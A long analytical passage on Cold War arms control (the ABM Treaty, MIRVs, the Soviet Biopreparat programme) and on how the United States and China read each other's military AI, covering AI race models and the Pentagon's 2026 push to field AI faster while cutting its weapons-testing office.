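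Some people in Washington doubted that the two governments wanted the same thing. One warned the U.S. Senate in the early 1970s that Americans saw the arms talks as a joint search for stability, while the Soviets saw them as another contest for advantage. That may well have been right, but the ABM Treaty did not depend on Soviet goodwill. An official who accepted the deterrence model could support the treaty as long as satellites could check Soviet compliance.

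The United States eventually withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Article XV allowed either country to leave with six months' notice if it judged its "supreme interests" to be in jeopardy. In November 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) noted that the George W. Bush administration was determined to be rid of the treaty's limits and considered a national missile defence essential. Bush gave notice that December, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, which cleared the way for the Pentagon to field new interceptors. Russia strongly disliked the decision but had six months' warning of it.

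### The missing ban on multiple warheads

The agreements of 1972 did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads carried on a single missile that can each go to a different target. One argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm a missile defence, so they were partly a product of the race that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. The treaty weakened that argument, but the United States had already begun to deploy MIRVs.

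To check a ban on deployed MIRVs, inspectors would have had to look inside the missiles, because satellites could count silos but could not see under a nose cone. Flight tests were much easier to monitor. A military would not trust a new way of releasing warheads until it had tested it many times over long distances, and ships, aircraft and radars could track the warheads as they separated and fell. A test ban had to come before the tests were complete, because after that a country could load the warheads into its silos without outsiders noticing.

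The Nixon administration knew this was possible. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), a specialist blog, an advisory committee under the veteran official John McCloy told the administration that it could monitor a ban on flight tests without on-site inspections. The blog attributes what followed to American leaders' desire for freedom of action and says that verification was a secondary concern.

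The CIA's record supports the committee. The Soviet Union began testing its largest missile, the SS-9, with several warheads in mid-1968, and the CIA had counted 17 tests by April 1970. The agency's director, Richard Helms, insisted that these were not MIRVs. The warheads fell in a cluster, and nobody could aim them separately. According to Time magazine, the White House spent much of 1969 resisting this conclusion and eventually pushed Helms to weaken the agency's estimates. In November 1970 Helms wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to point out that the agency had been right. Unlike in the missile gap, when the agencies lacked evidence and guessed high, they now had good evidence, but the politicians preferred a more frightening reading of it.

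*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper on the talks, describes how supporters of a MIRV ban in the State Department fought opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. The opponents hoped that MIRVs would restore American nuclear superiority, and they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a ban. The American proposal in 1970 included on-site inspections, which the Soviet side was almost sure to refuse, while the Soviet counter-proposal allowed flight tests, which the Soviet Union still needed to carry out.

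The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs in the mid-1970s, on missiles that were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. Firing two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would take 2,000 single-warhead missiles, more than the Soviet Union had. With ten warheads per missile, it would take only 200, and the attacker could keep the rest in reserve. By the end of the decade many American strategists feared such an attack. The danger was smaller than it sounded, because submarines still gave the United States a second-strike capability. But a silo holding several warheads is a tempting target, and its owner has more reason to adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This loss of safety lasted much longer than the American lead in MIRVs, which was about five years.

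### A weapons programme inside the drug industry

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and between 1970 and 1972 the United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to expand their own programme. The Soviet records are still closed, so most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who worked in the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with them.

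The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was producing little, and some senior officers wanted to close it because nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected chemist, saved the programme. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West, and is supposed to have complained that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but several scientists told interviewers that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to win influence and money for his field. His ally in the defence ministry, General Yefim Smirnov, had run the old programme and did not want to lose it.

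A secret order of 1971 set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but answered to the defence ministry. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, and this gave Biopreparat its cover. A fermentation tank used for a vaccine strain can be used for anthrax a month later. Zilinskas lists 15 agents that the programme turned into weapons, including smallpox, plague, anthrax, Marburg virus and several diseases of livestock. Its scientists also genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard history, reports that the programme employed up to 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, which may be a peak or a running total.

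The first strong clue came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages, killing dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it from outside, and the Soviet Union continued the programme, moving production to Kazakhstan. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that American intelligence on the programme during the 1970s was meagre and often of dubious value.

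In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had managed part of Biopreparat, defected and told British and American officials about the secret programme. By then, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for more than fifteen years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, and Russia promised to let British and American experts into the plants. It never opened the military ones, and since Vladimir Putin took office it has officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

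### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

If Soviet leaders sincerely believed that the United States had kept its germ weapons, Biopreparat might be an extreme product of the security dilemma. There is some evidence that they did. In 1967, while the American programme was still running, a top-secret decree called for Soviet work to match it. After the convention, KGB officers told staff in the secret laboratories, at compulsory briefings, that the Americans were still developing such weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were being converted into cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The theory in Moscow was that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of the former laboratories could not disprove.

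American publications probably added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article on "ethnic weapons" that would exploit genetic differences between populations. Such an article in a Soviet military journal would have meant official approval, and Soviet readers may have assumed the same was true in America.

There is also good reason to doubt that top Soviet officials really believed this. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had stopped. Soviet military intelligence regularly exaggerated American strength to win money for projects that generals wanted, and such reports were obviously useful to Smirnov. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would "string along with the capitalists" for a while but continue large military programmes, so that it could take a more aggressive line by the mid-1980s.

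The programme's likely uses also suggest that it was not driven simply by fear. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes plans to spread plagues among Americans who had survived a nuclear attack. Such weapons depended partly on surprise, because an enemy who knew about them could prepare vaccines and drugs. A government that only wanted to deter a germ attack would want its enemy to know that it could reply in kind, though the convention made it impossible for the Soviet Union to say so.

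American deception may have encouraged Soviet weapons work. From 1959 the FBI and the Army ran a sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent who passed information to Soviet intelligence for two decades. According to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, some of it was false and exaggerated the American chemical weapons programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, has suggested that the operation spurred Soviet work on chemical and biological agents. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), he asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" because it implied in the late 1960s that the United States had a secret biological programme.

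They claim only that it may have strengthened an existing belief, which seems about right. The lies Cassidy passed on about chemical weapons are better documented than any about germs, and the Soviet programme was decades older than the deception. Zilinskas listed six reasons for the decision of 1969–71, and deception was not one of them. Ambitious scientists, a general who wanted to save his programme and a military that copied every new Western technology probably explain most of the decision. The supposed American threat gave them an argument that nobody in Moscow could easily refute.

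The fear did not become a self-fulfilling prophecy either. Soviet officials predicted that the Americans would keep germ weapons, but the Americans, who did not know about Biopreparat, never went back to them. The secrecy that allowed the Soviet Union to cheat also kept the United States from responding, so no race followed. The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had stopped but had no convincing way to show it.

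### Why one treaty held and the other didn't

The table compares the two subjects of the treaties with the multiple warheads that neither treaty covered.

| | Missile defences | Multiple warheads | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility of a breach | High, because radars and launch sites stand in the open | High during flight tests, low afterwards | Low; the best evidence was an accident and a defector |
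| Military value of cheating | Low against a large arsenal | High | Disputed, and partly dependent on surprise |
| Time needed to break out | Years | Years before testing, much less after it | Perhaps weeks, with strains and a plant ready |
| Overlap with civilian work | Slight | Slight | Extensive |

Sceptics argue that the missile treaty lasted so long because neither side's defences worked well, so neither gave up much. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months. It left the treaty when its leaders decided that a limited defence was worth having. The explanation also fits MIRVs. They worked, and a government that could have checked a ban chose not to pursue one seriously. Being able to verify compliance by satellite did not give countries a reason to agree to limits.

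The biological weapons treaty suggests that low military value isn't enough to keep a treaty alive. Many Soviet officers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and even at its end the Soviet programme had not completed a system for delivering germs by its largest missile. The Soviet Union still cheated for twenty years, in a field where cheating was easy to hide. The ABM Treaty probably needed both the poor performance of missile defences, which kept the temptation to cheat small, and satellites, which kept each government from imagining that the other had secretly solved the problem. Without satellites, a false belief in a Soviet defence could have grown as the belief in a missile gap did.

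Civilian overlap made biological weapons harder to control, but not impossible. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in what they call a "dead zone", where outsiders cannot tell military from civilian uses and inspections would expose too many unrelated secrets. Of the five technologies they place there, including drones and cyber weapons, only biology has an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no means of verification. Yet chemical weapons receive the same marks on both of their scales, and a treaty with intrusive inspections has covered them since 1997, so governments that want inspections can sometimes get them. Governments also negotiated over inspections for biology in the 1990s, but Daley notes that those talks failed partly because of disputes about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

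### Where AI belongs

Most military AI resembles biology more than missile defence. Banks, hospitals and armies use the same chips and much of the same software. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe classify semiconductors and high-performance computers as deeply embedded in civilian life, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. They exclude both technologies from their main test because neither is a weapon in itself and states have had little reason to restrict them. A government could convert a civilian model to military work inside an ordinary office, leaving even less to see than there was at Biopreparat.

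The largest AI systems are an exception because training one takes thousands of advanced chips in one or more data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. Satellites can find these buildings. Daley says this computing power "sits uneasily between the cases" of silos and fermenters. Finding a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are training a chatbot or analysing intelligence, and an inspector who could tell would also learn a good deal about the owner's other work.

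The MIRV flight test may be the closest parallel to a large training run, which is expensive, takes time and leaves traces before the model is ready. Afterwards the owner can copy the model to other machines, and outsiders have little to count. Daley cautions that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been copied provides information too late to serve as a warning.

The parallel is limited, because every extra MIRV needed a physical warhead and missile, while copying a model costs almost nothing. Developers can also improve a finished model without another training run by giving it more computing time for each problem. And a limit on the largest training runs would not cover a program that steers a small drone, which needs no giant data centre.

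The reasons for restraint also differ. The ABM Treaty depended on both governments accepting that each could destroy the other whatever either did. If a lead in AI proved lasting and decisive, the leader would have no such reason to hold back. The biological ban was simple because armies had few everyday uses for pathogens and could renounce the whole class of weapon. Armies already use AI to plan supplies, translate documents and sort images, and they will not renounce all of that. A treaty would have to separate permitted from forbidden uses of the same machines, and a country that complied could face the problem the Americans had in 1972. It could invite visitors to watch it delete a forbidden model, but it could not easily show them that no other copy existed.

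## The United States and China: how each has read the other's military AI since 2014

The United States and China each have to guess what military AI the other is building, and why, from speeches, budgets, exercises and commercial products, because they cannot count it as they could count missile silos by satellite. Both governments have described many of their own steps as responses to the other. Some of these descriptions are accurate, but several programmes would probably have gone ahead without a rival, and some of the strongest reactions were to events that involved neither military.

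### From the Third Offset to "intelligentised" warfare

The Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy in November 2014. By "offset" the Pentagon means a technology that makes up for an enemy's advantage in numbers or position. Nuclear weapons did this against the Soviet army in the 1950s, as did guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China had enough guided missiles of its own to threaten American bases and aircraft carriers in the western Pacific. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, hoped to regain the advantage mainly with autonomous machines and with software that helped soldiers work alongside them.

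American officials said openly that Chinese and Russian weapons had prompted this, but they were reacting to missiles rather than to Chinese AI. Chinese officers could reply that China built its missiles in response to the two aircraft carrier groups that President Clinton sent towards Taiwan in 1996, so the exchange has no neutral starting point.

Work also worried about speed. In 2016 he asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a classic security dilemma, because one state's faster reactions make other states less safe and push them to automate too. No competitor had such machines when Work spoke, but the obvious way to prepare for a rival that might one day have them was to build something similar.

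In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Three days after the last game, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote on a Chinese military website that AI was "disruptively changing the rules of the game". Some Chinese scholars later wrote about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. American writers called a similar idea "hyperwar". Chen was clearly reacting to something foreign, but it was a company's demonstration, which restraint by the Pentagon would not have prevented.

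Both governments launched large programmes in 2017. In April, Work set up Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to pick out objects in drone video. Analysts had far more video than they could watch, much of it from the war against Islamic State, so they needed the software regardless of what China did. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Most of the plan concerned industry, research and public services, though it also called for civilian and military organisations to share AI. It described AI as a new focus of international competition, and the White House had published an AI research strategy the previous October. The Chinese plan is therefore better evidence of economic rivalry than of a military reaction, and it came too soon after Maven to be a response to it.

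Each side still treated the other's programme as a warning. American officials cited the 2030 target as a reason for urgency. Chinese military writers took up the phrase "algorithmic warfare", which came from Maven's official name.

In October 2017 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress that the armed forces should speed up their "intelligentisation". In Chinese doctrine this is the latest of three stages of modernisation. Mechanisation gives armed forces tanks and ships, informatisation connects them through sensors and networks, and intelligentisation adds AI that finds targets, proposes decisions and controls groups of uncrewed weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said intelligentised war was "on the horizon" and accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority through new technology.

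Chinese leaders blamed Washington in the white paper, but that doesn't show that Washington caused the policy. The Chinese military had been studying American methods since the Gulf War of 1991 and adopting what seemed to work. It would very likely have taken up AI even if American officials had never mentioned China.

### Chips, minerals and drones

The exchange became more direct in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The stated aim was to stop the Chinese military from using the chips to develop weapons. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the rules again, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. This is the best-documented case of one side responding to the other. China's spending on a domestic chip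 industry is less clearly a response, because the government set up its main investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, though the controls made the effort more urgent and brought it customers.

Export controls also create a problem of distinguishability, because the chips have both civilian and military uses. Chinese leaders could not easily tell whether the controls were meant to limit their military or to hold back their whole economy.

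In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose) within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and people, so the Pentagon was again responding to a conventional buildup with autonomous machines.

Replicator had trouble from the start. Three months in, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that it presented immense technological and personnel challenges. Robertson (2025) described its prospects in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* in January 2025, when the administration that had created it was about to leave office. Press accounts that summer put deliveries in the hundreds rather than the thousands. *Pentagon'dan otonom savaş hamlesi*, a report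 in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya, blames expensive production, slow progress and difficulty connecting the drones to command systems. The Pentagon later folded Replicator into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

The Pentagon had kept most details of Replicator secret, so Chinese planners had to rely mainly on its announced target of thousands of drones by 2025. If they prepared for that many, they were preparing for a force that mostly did not exist, as American planners had done after Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles.

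Since 2025 American officials have talked more about other wars, and the US has had reasons to build up its drone forces that don't depend on China. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* connects the rush to field small drones with Ukrainian and Israeli attacks launched from behind enemy lines, and with cheap Iranian drones that destroyed radars worth millions. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put uncrewed systems under a single manager in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for October 2027, citing the lessons of Ukraine (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The US command responsible for Latin America is starting its own drone unit, partly to fight drug traffickers.

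China's recent programmes look similar. At a parade in September 2025 it displayed armed robots and uncrewed aircraft and submarines. At an exercise that year it also showed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, according to Peter Quaranto's 2026 essay for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. Chinese officers had watched the war in Ukraine too, and Chinese factories already made most of the world's small civilian drones. Two armies that learn from the same war will buy similar equipment even if neither is watching the other.

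### Does the spending amount to an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires two or more countries of roughly comparable strength to raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of competition between them rather than domestic forces. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25.

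Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and rivalry, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and its largest effect on national power may come through the civilian economy.

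The American figures have grown a great deal since then. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for uncrewed systems through DAWG. That is about four times the previous year's request for autonomous systems across all the services, which was about $13.4 billion. It is also 237 times the $225.9 million DAWG received the year before, but that comparison overstates the growth because the new request includes work that other parts of the Pentagon used to pay for. According to Task & Purpose, DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money.

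According to the breakdown in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026), $16.9 billion would go to uncrewed systems themselves, $13.5 billion to supply in contested areas, $4.5 billion to software that lets machines work together, and $14.4 billion, more than a quarter of the total, to stopping other people's drones. In October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion through a special budget procedure, but it is unclear whether this is the same money.

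However, Wallace's test applies to total military spending. The Finnish report *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, from Verkkouutiset, puts the whole 2027 defence request at $1.5 trillion, up from about $1 trillion the year before. If Congress approved all of it, growth in American military spending would be far above Wallace's threshold, but uncrewed systems would account for less than 4 per cent of the total.

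Chinese figures are less reliable. Since 2022 Beijing has announced defence budget increases of about 7 per cent a year, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that true spending was 40 to 90 per cent higher than the official budget, though higher spending does not necessarily mean faster growth. For AI alone, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used published contracts from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year. That was a little under 1 per cent of the official defence budget, a similar share to the American one. However, the American estimate covers research while the Chinese one covers purchases, and it would miss any secret contracts.

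Scharre's conclusion still holds on these numbers, though less clearly than in 2021. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, and only the American side shows signs of it. Chinese budgets have grown at nearly the same rate through Replicator, the chip controls and a change of American president. In Richardson's terms, this looks more like a large constant term g than a strong reaction coefficient k, although spending could have shifted towards AI without changing the overall growth rate.

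Scharre thought that competition could leave both countries worse off even without an arms race. If each automates to keep up with the other, war may become too fast for political leaders to control, with neither side gaining an advantage. He compared this to automated trading, which has caused sudden market crashes. A regulator can halt trading on a stock exchange, but no regulator can halt fighting between states.

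He also feared that militaries would field unsafe systems in order to be first. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was racing to build such an aircraft. Militaries evidently skip tests for ordinary budget reasons too, so better relations with China would remove only part of this risk.

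### Is it safer to know where the other side stands?

Meserole (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody knows how armies will use it or how powerful it will become. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what tanks and aircraft could do, but most did not foresee how Germany would combine them. AI adds doubt about the technology itself, since a breakthrough could make today's forecasts useless. A cautious planner has to allow for both a surprising use of ordinary AI and a rival with much better AI.

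He suggested that each side could reduce the doubt by demonstrating new tactics in public, as China's navy had done with a test of more than 50 drones. He also warned against cutting all trade in AI technology, because markets give each country information about what the other can do. The United States has since restricted some of this trade through chip controls, which may slow Chinese military AI but also give Chinese companies a reason to hide which chips they have and how they got them.

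*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), a study of nuclear forces, points out that uncertainty can also make governments more careful. A commander who doubts a system may refuse to rely on it. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest in periods of hype, when people think a technology works better than it does. If he is right, the amount of uncertainty matters less than whether governments respond to it by rushing or waiting.

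*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that more information can even be harmful. It models teams, which could be governments, racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

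Suppose enmity (e) is 1 and two teams know that one of them leads by 0.4. The laggard has nothing to lose from a disaster, so it drops all precautions. To stay ahead, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the laggard has something to lose from a disaster and competes less fiercely. The leader can then keep a safety level of 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

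The next table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to average over all the capabilities two teams might have. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

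In every column, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the teams take large risks whenever they are close. Both situations become rarer as skill matters more (higher μ), but when μ is high, two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak, so they are less safe when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. The right-hand column shows that the reverse is true when enmity is low and skill matters little.

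This seems to contradict Meserole, but the result depends heavily on assuming that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead made each state's chance of winning depend on its score, k, and on a number, m, for "decisiveness". The chance is e^(mk) divided by the sum of that term for both states, where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, so cutting corners gains little, but it wins 98 per cent of the time when m is 20.

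Greater decisiveness usually made the race more dangerous. In one worked example, public information was safer than private information until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77 per cent of the time. Below that level, the calming effect of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found more risk when the loser's tests could cause a disaster too, because each state's caution then slows only itself but also protects its rival.

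Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) extended the race model by letting states wait until they understood a technology better. In their model, a laggard cuts corners when it is very hostile and fairly close to the leader, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A less hostile or weaker laggard waits. Making a technology safer can fail to reduce the overall risk, because states become more willing to use it. If this model describes the United States and China, chip controls that keep China slightly behind may be more dangerous than no controls or controls that keep it far behind. A laboratory study with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), supports part of this.

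Later models differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who fear second place so much that they race however large the catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for real governments, so the models can show which conditions would be dangerous but not whether those conditions exist. The models also assume a prize for finishing first. That may suit the most powerful general AI systems, but a drone programme like Replicator has no point at which one side finishes first.

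### Talk of a race

A government needs little evidence to believe that it is in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence, including that somebody else is racing or probably will. If two governments act on that assumption, each gives the other evidence that it is true. Even opponents of military AI have encouraged the belief. In 2015 a group of AI researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Merton also used the word "inevitable" to describe his two nations drifting into war.

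Scharre advises governments to avoid such language because it may encourage others to skip tests. He recognises that officials use it to speed up a slow bureaucracy, since a foreign rival is a persuasive reason to hurry. But analysts in Beijing cannot easily tell whether a speech is meant to hurry Pentagon buyers or to state what the United States intends to do with its weapons. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy promised to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", which a Chinese reader might reasonably take as a threat.

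In September 2026 Hegseth named Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril among the leaders of Project Meridian, which will study what future wars require. Their companies sell military technology and gain if the Pentagon buys quickly. As with the Air Force and its missile forecasts, this financial interest does not by itself make their advice wrong.

There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has changed what China builds. The Chinese military adopted its long-term goals for AI before most of the American speeches about a race, and its internal debates are secret. The effect on the United States is easier to see, because American officials cite the race when they ask for money and faster approval.

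### Taiwan and the case for deterrence

Taiwan makes it hard to explain all this as a misunderstanding, because the two governments understand each other fairly well on the subject and want incompatible things. China claims the island, has never renounced the use of force against it, and has held several large exercises around it since 2022. American intelligence officials say that Xi ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though this does not mean he has decided to invade.

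Under the deterrence model, American drones make war less likely by making an invasion of Taiwan harder. An invasion fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometres of open water at the narrowest point. American planners' "Hellscape" concept includes swarms of uncrewed boats to counter a Chinese attack, according to Verkkouutiset. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure isn't always bad. If Chinese leaders don't start a war over Taiwan because they are less sure of winning it, the weapons have deterred them.

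These drones also come close to what Jervis meant by a distinguishable defensive weapon. Small boats kept near Taiwan can sink landing ships but can do little to Chinese cities. However, Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it sees weapons that protect the island as helping to break up the country. Reassurance about American intentions would not remove that objection without concessions on Taiwan itself. Other American systems are harder to classify, because software that finds landing ships might also help find the mobile missiles that China's nuclear deterrent depends on.

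The steady growth of China's budget supports the deterrence reading, or at least counts against the idea that American AI programmes are driving the Chinese buildup. Jervis's check on whether other countries share the fear also supports the deterrence reading. Japan has sharply raised its defence spending, and the Philippines has given American forces access to more bases. Both are American allies close to Taiwan with a good deal at stake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a distant neutral country's would be.

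The spiral model does better at explaining the competition in speed and general AI. Robert Work feared machines that no competitor had built, and Chinese officers feared a style of war that they had inferred partly from a board game. Neither fear has much to do with who governs Taiwan. A government can arm against an invasion without racing to automate decisions, and arming may well be right even if racing is a mistake.

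Deterrence is also a poor reason to cut testing short. Replicator's backers wanted thousands of drones quickly because they took the threat to Taiwan seriously, but the programme reportedly struggled to connect the drones to command systems. A swarm that lost contact with its commanders or attacked the wrong ships would not stop an invasion. Chinese planners would be less deterred if they learned of such faults, and without thorough testing, American commanders might not discover them until an invasion was under way.

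## The Pentagon's AI acceleration: why a defence ministry comes to reward speed over testing

Armed forces use operational testing to find out whether a weapon works. Its intended users try it in realistic conditions, and people who did not build or buy it judge the results. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut about two-thirds of the civilian posts in the office that oversees these trials. Eight months later the Pentagon told its staff to field AI faster and said it would rank many of their projects by speed. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed both orders, but the pressures behind them existed long before he took office.

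### The memo of 9 January 2026

In his AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins".

The memo lists seven "pace-setting projects", which range from new tactics for drone swarms to chatbots for the department's three million staff. Each must show users a first version within six months. Every service and command must also choose at least three projects of its own to follow these seven. The Pentagon's AI office must rank this second group "by speed and impact" and report every month to the deputy secretary.

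Pentagon officials are to decide which systems to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and how much they affect missions. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. New commercial models must reach users within 30 days of public release, and meeting this deadline will be a main criterion when the Pentagon buys models.

Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", which he explained mostly in terms of political bias. But the unclassified text doesn't require anyone to count how often a system fails in the field. "Mission impact" could be defined to include failures, though speed and usage are much easier to count.

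The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, which Congress has required by law, but it can waive most of the Pentagon's own rules on AI.

Hegseth told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, but the word can also mean agreement among departments, and he did not say which he meant. If he meant the first, the claim is too broad, because errors in targeting software can kill the wrong people, while a chatbot's errors in a supply form are a nuisance.

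The memo does call for a kind of testing. It tells staff to give AI to operators, gather feedback within days and release updates quickly. But the people who run these experiments also have an interest in protecting their place in the ranking.

### What the testing office lost

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over failed weapons, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the two armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so the office doesn't depend on the services that buy the weapons. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing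 matters because a weapon can meet its technical specifications and still be of little use in combat.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which Hegseth signed on 27 May 2025, said a review had found "non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. The table shows the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the reorganisation. The figures come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

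| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

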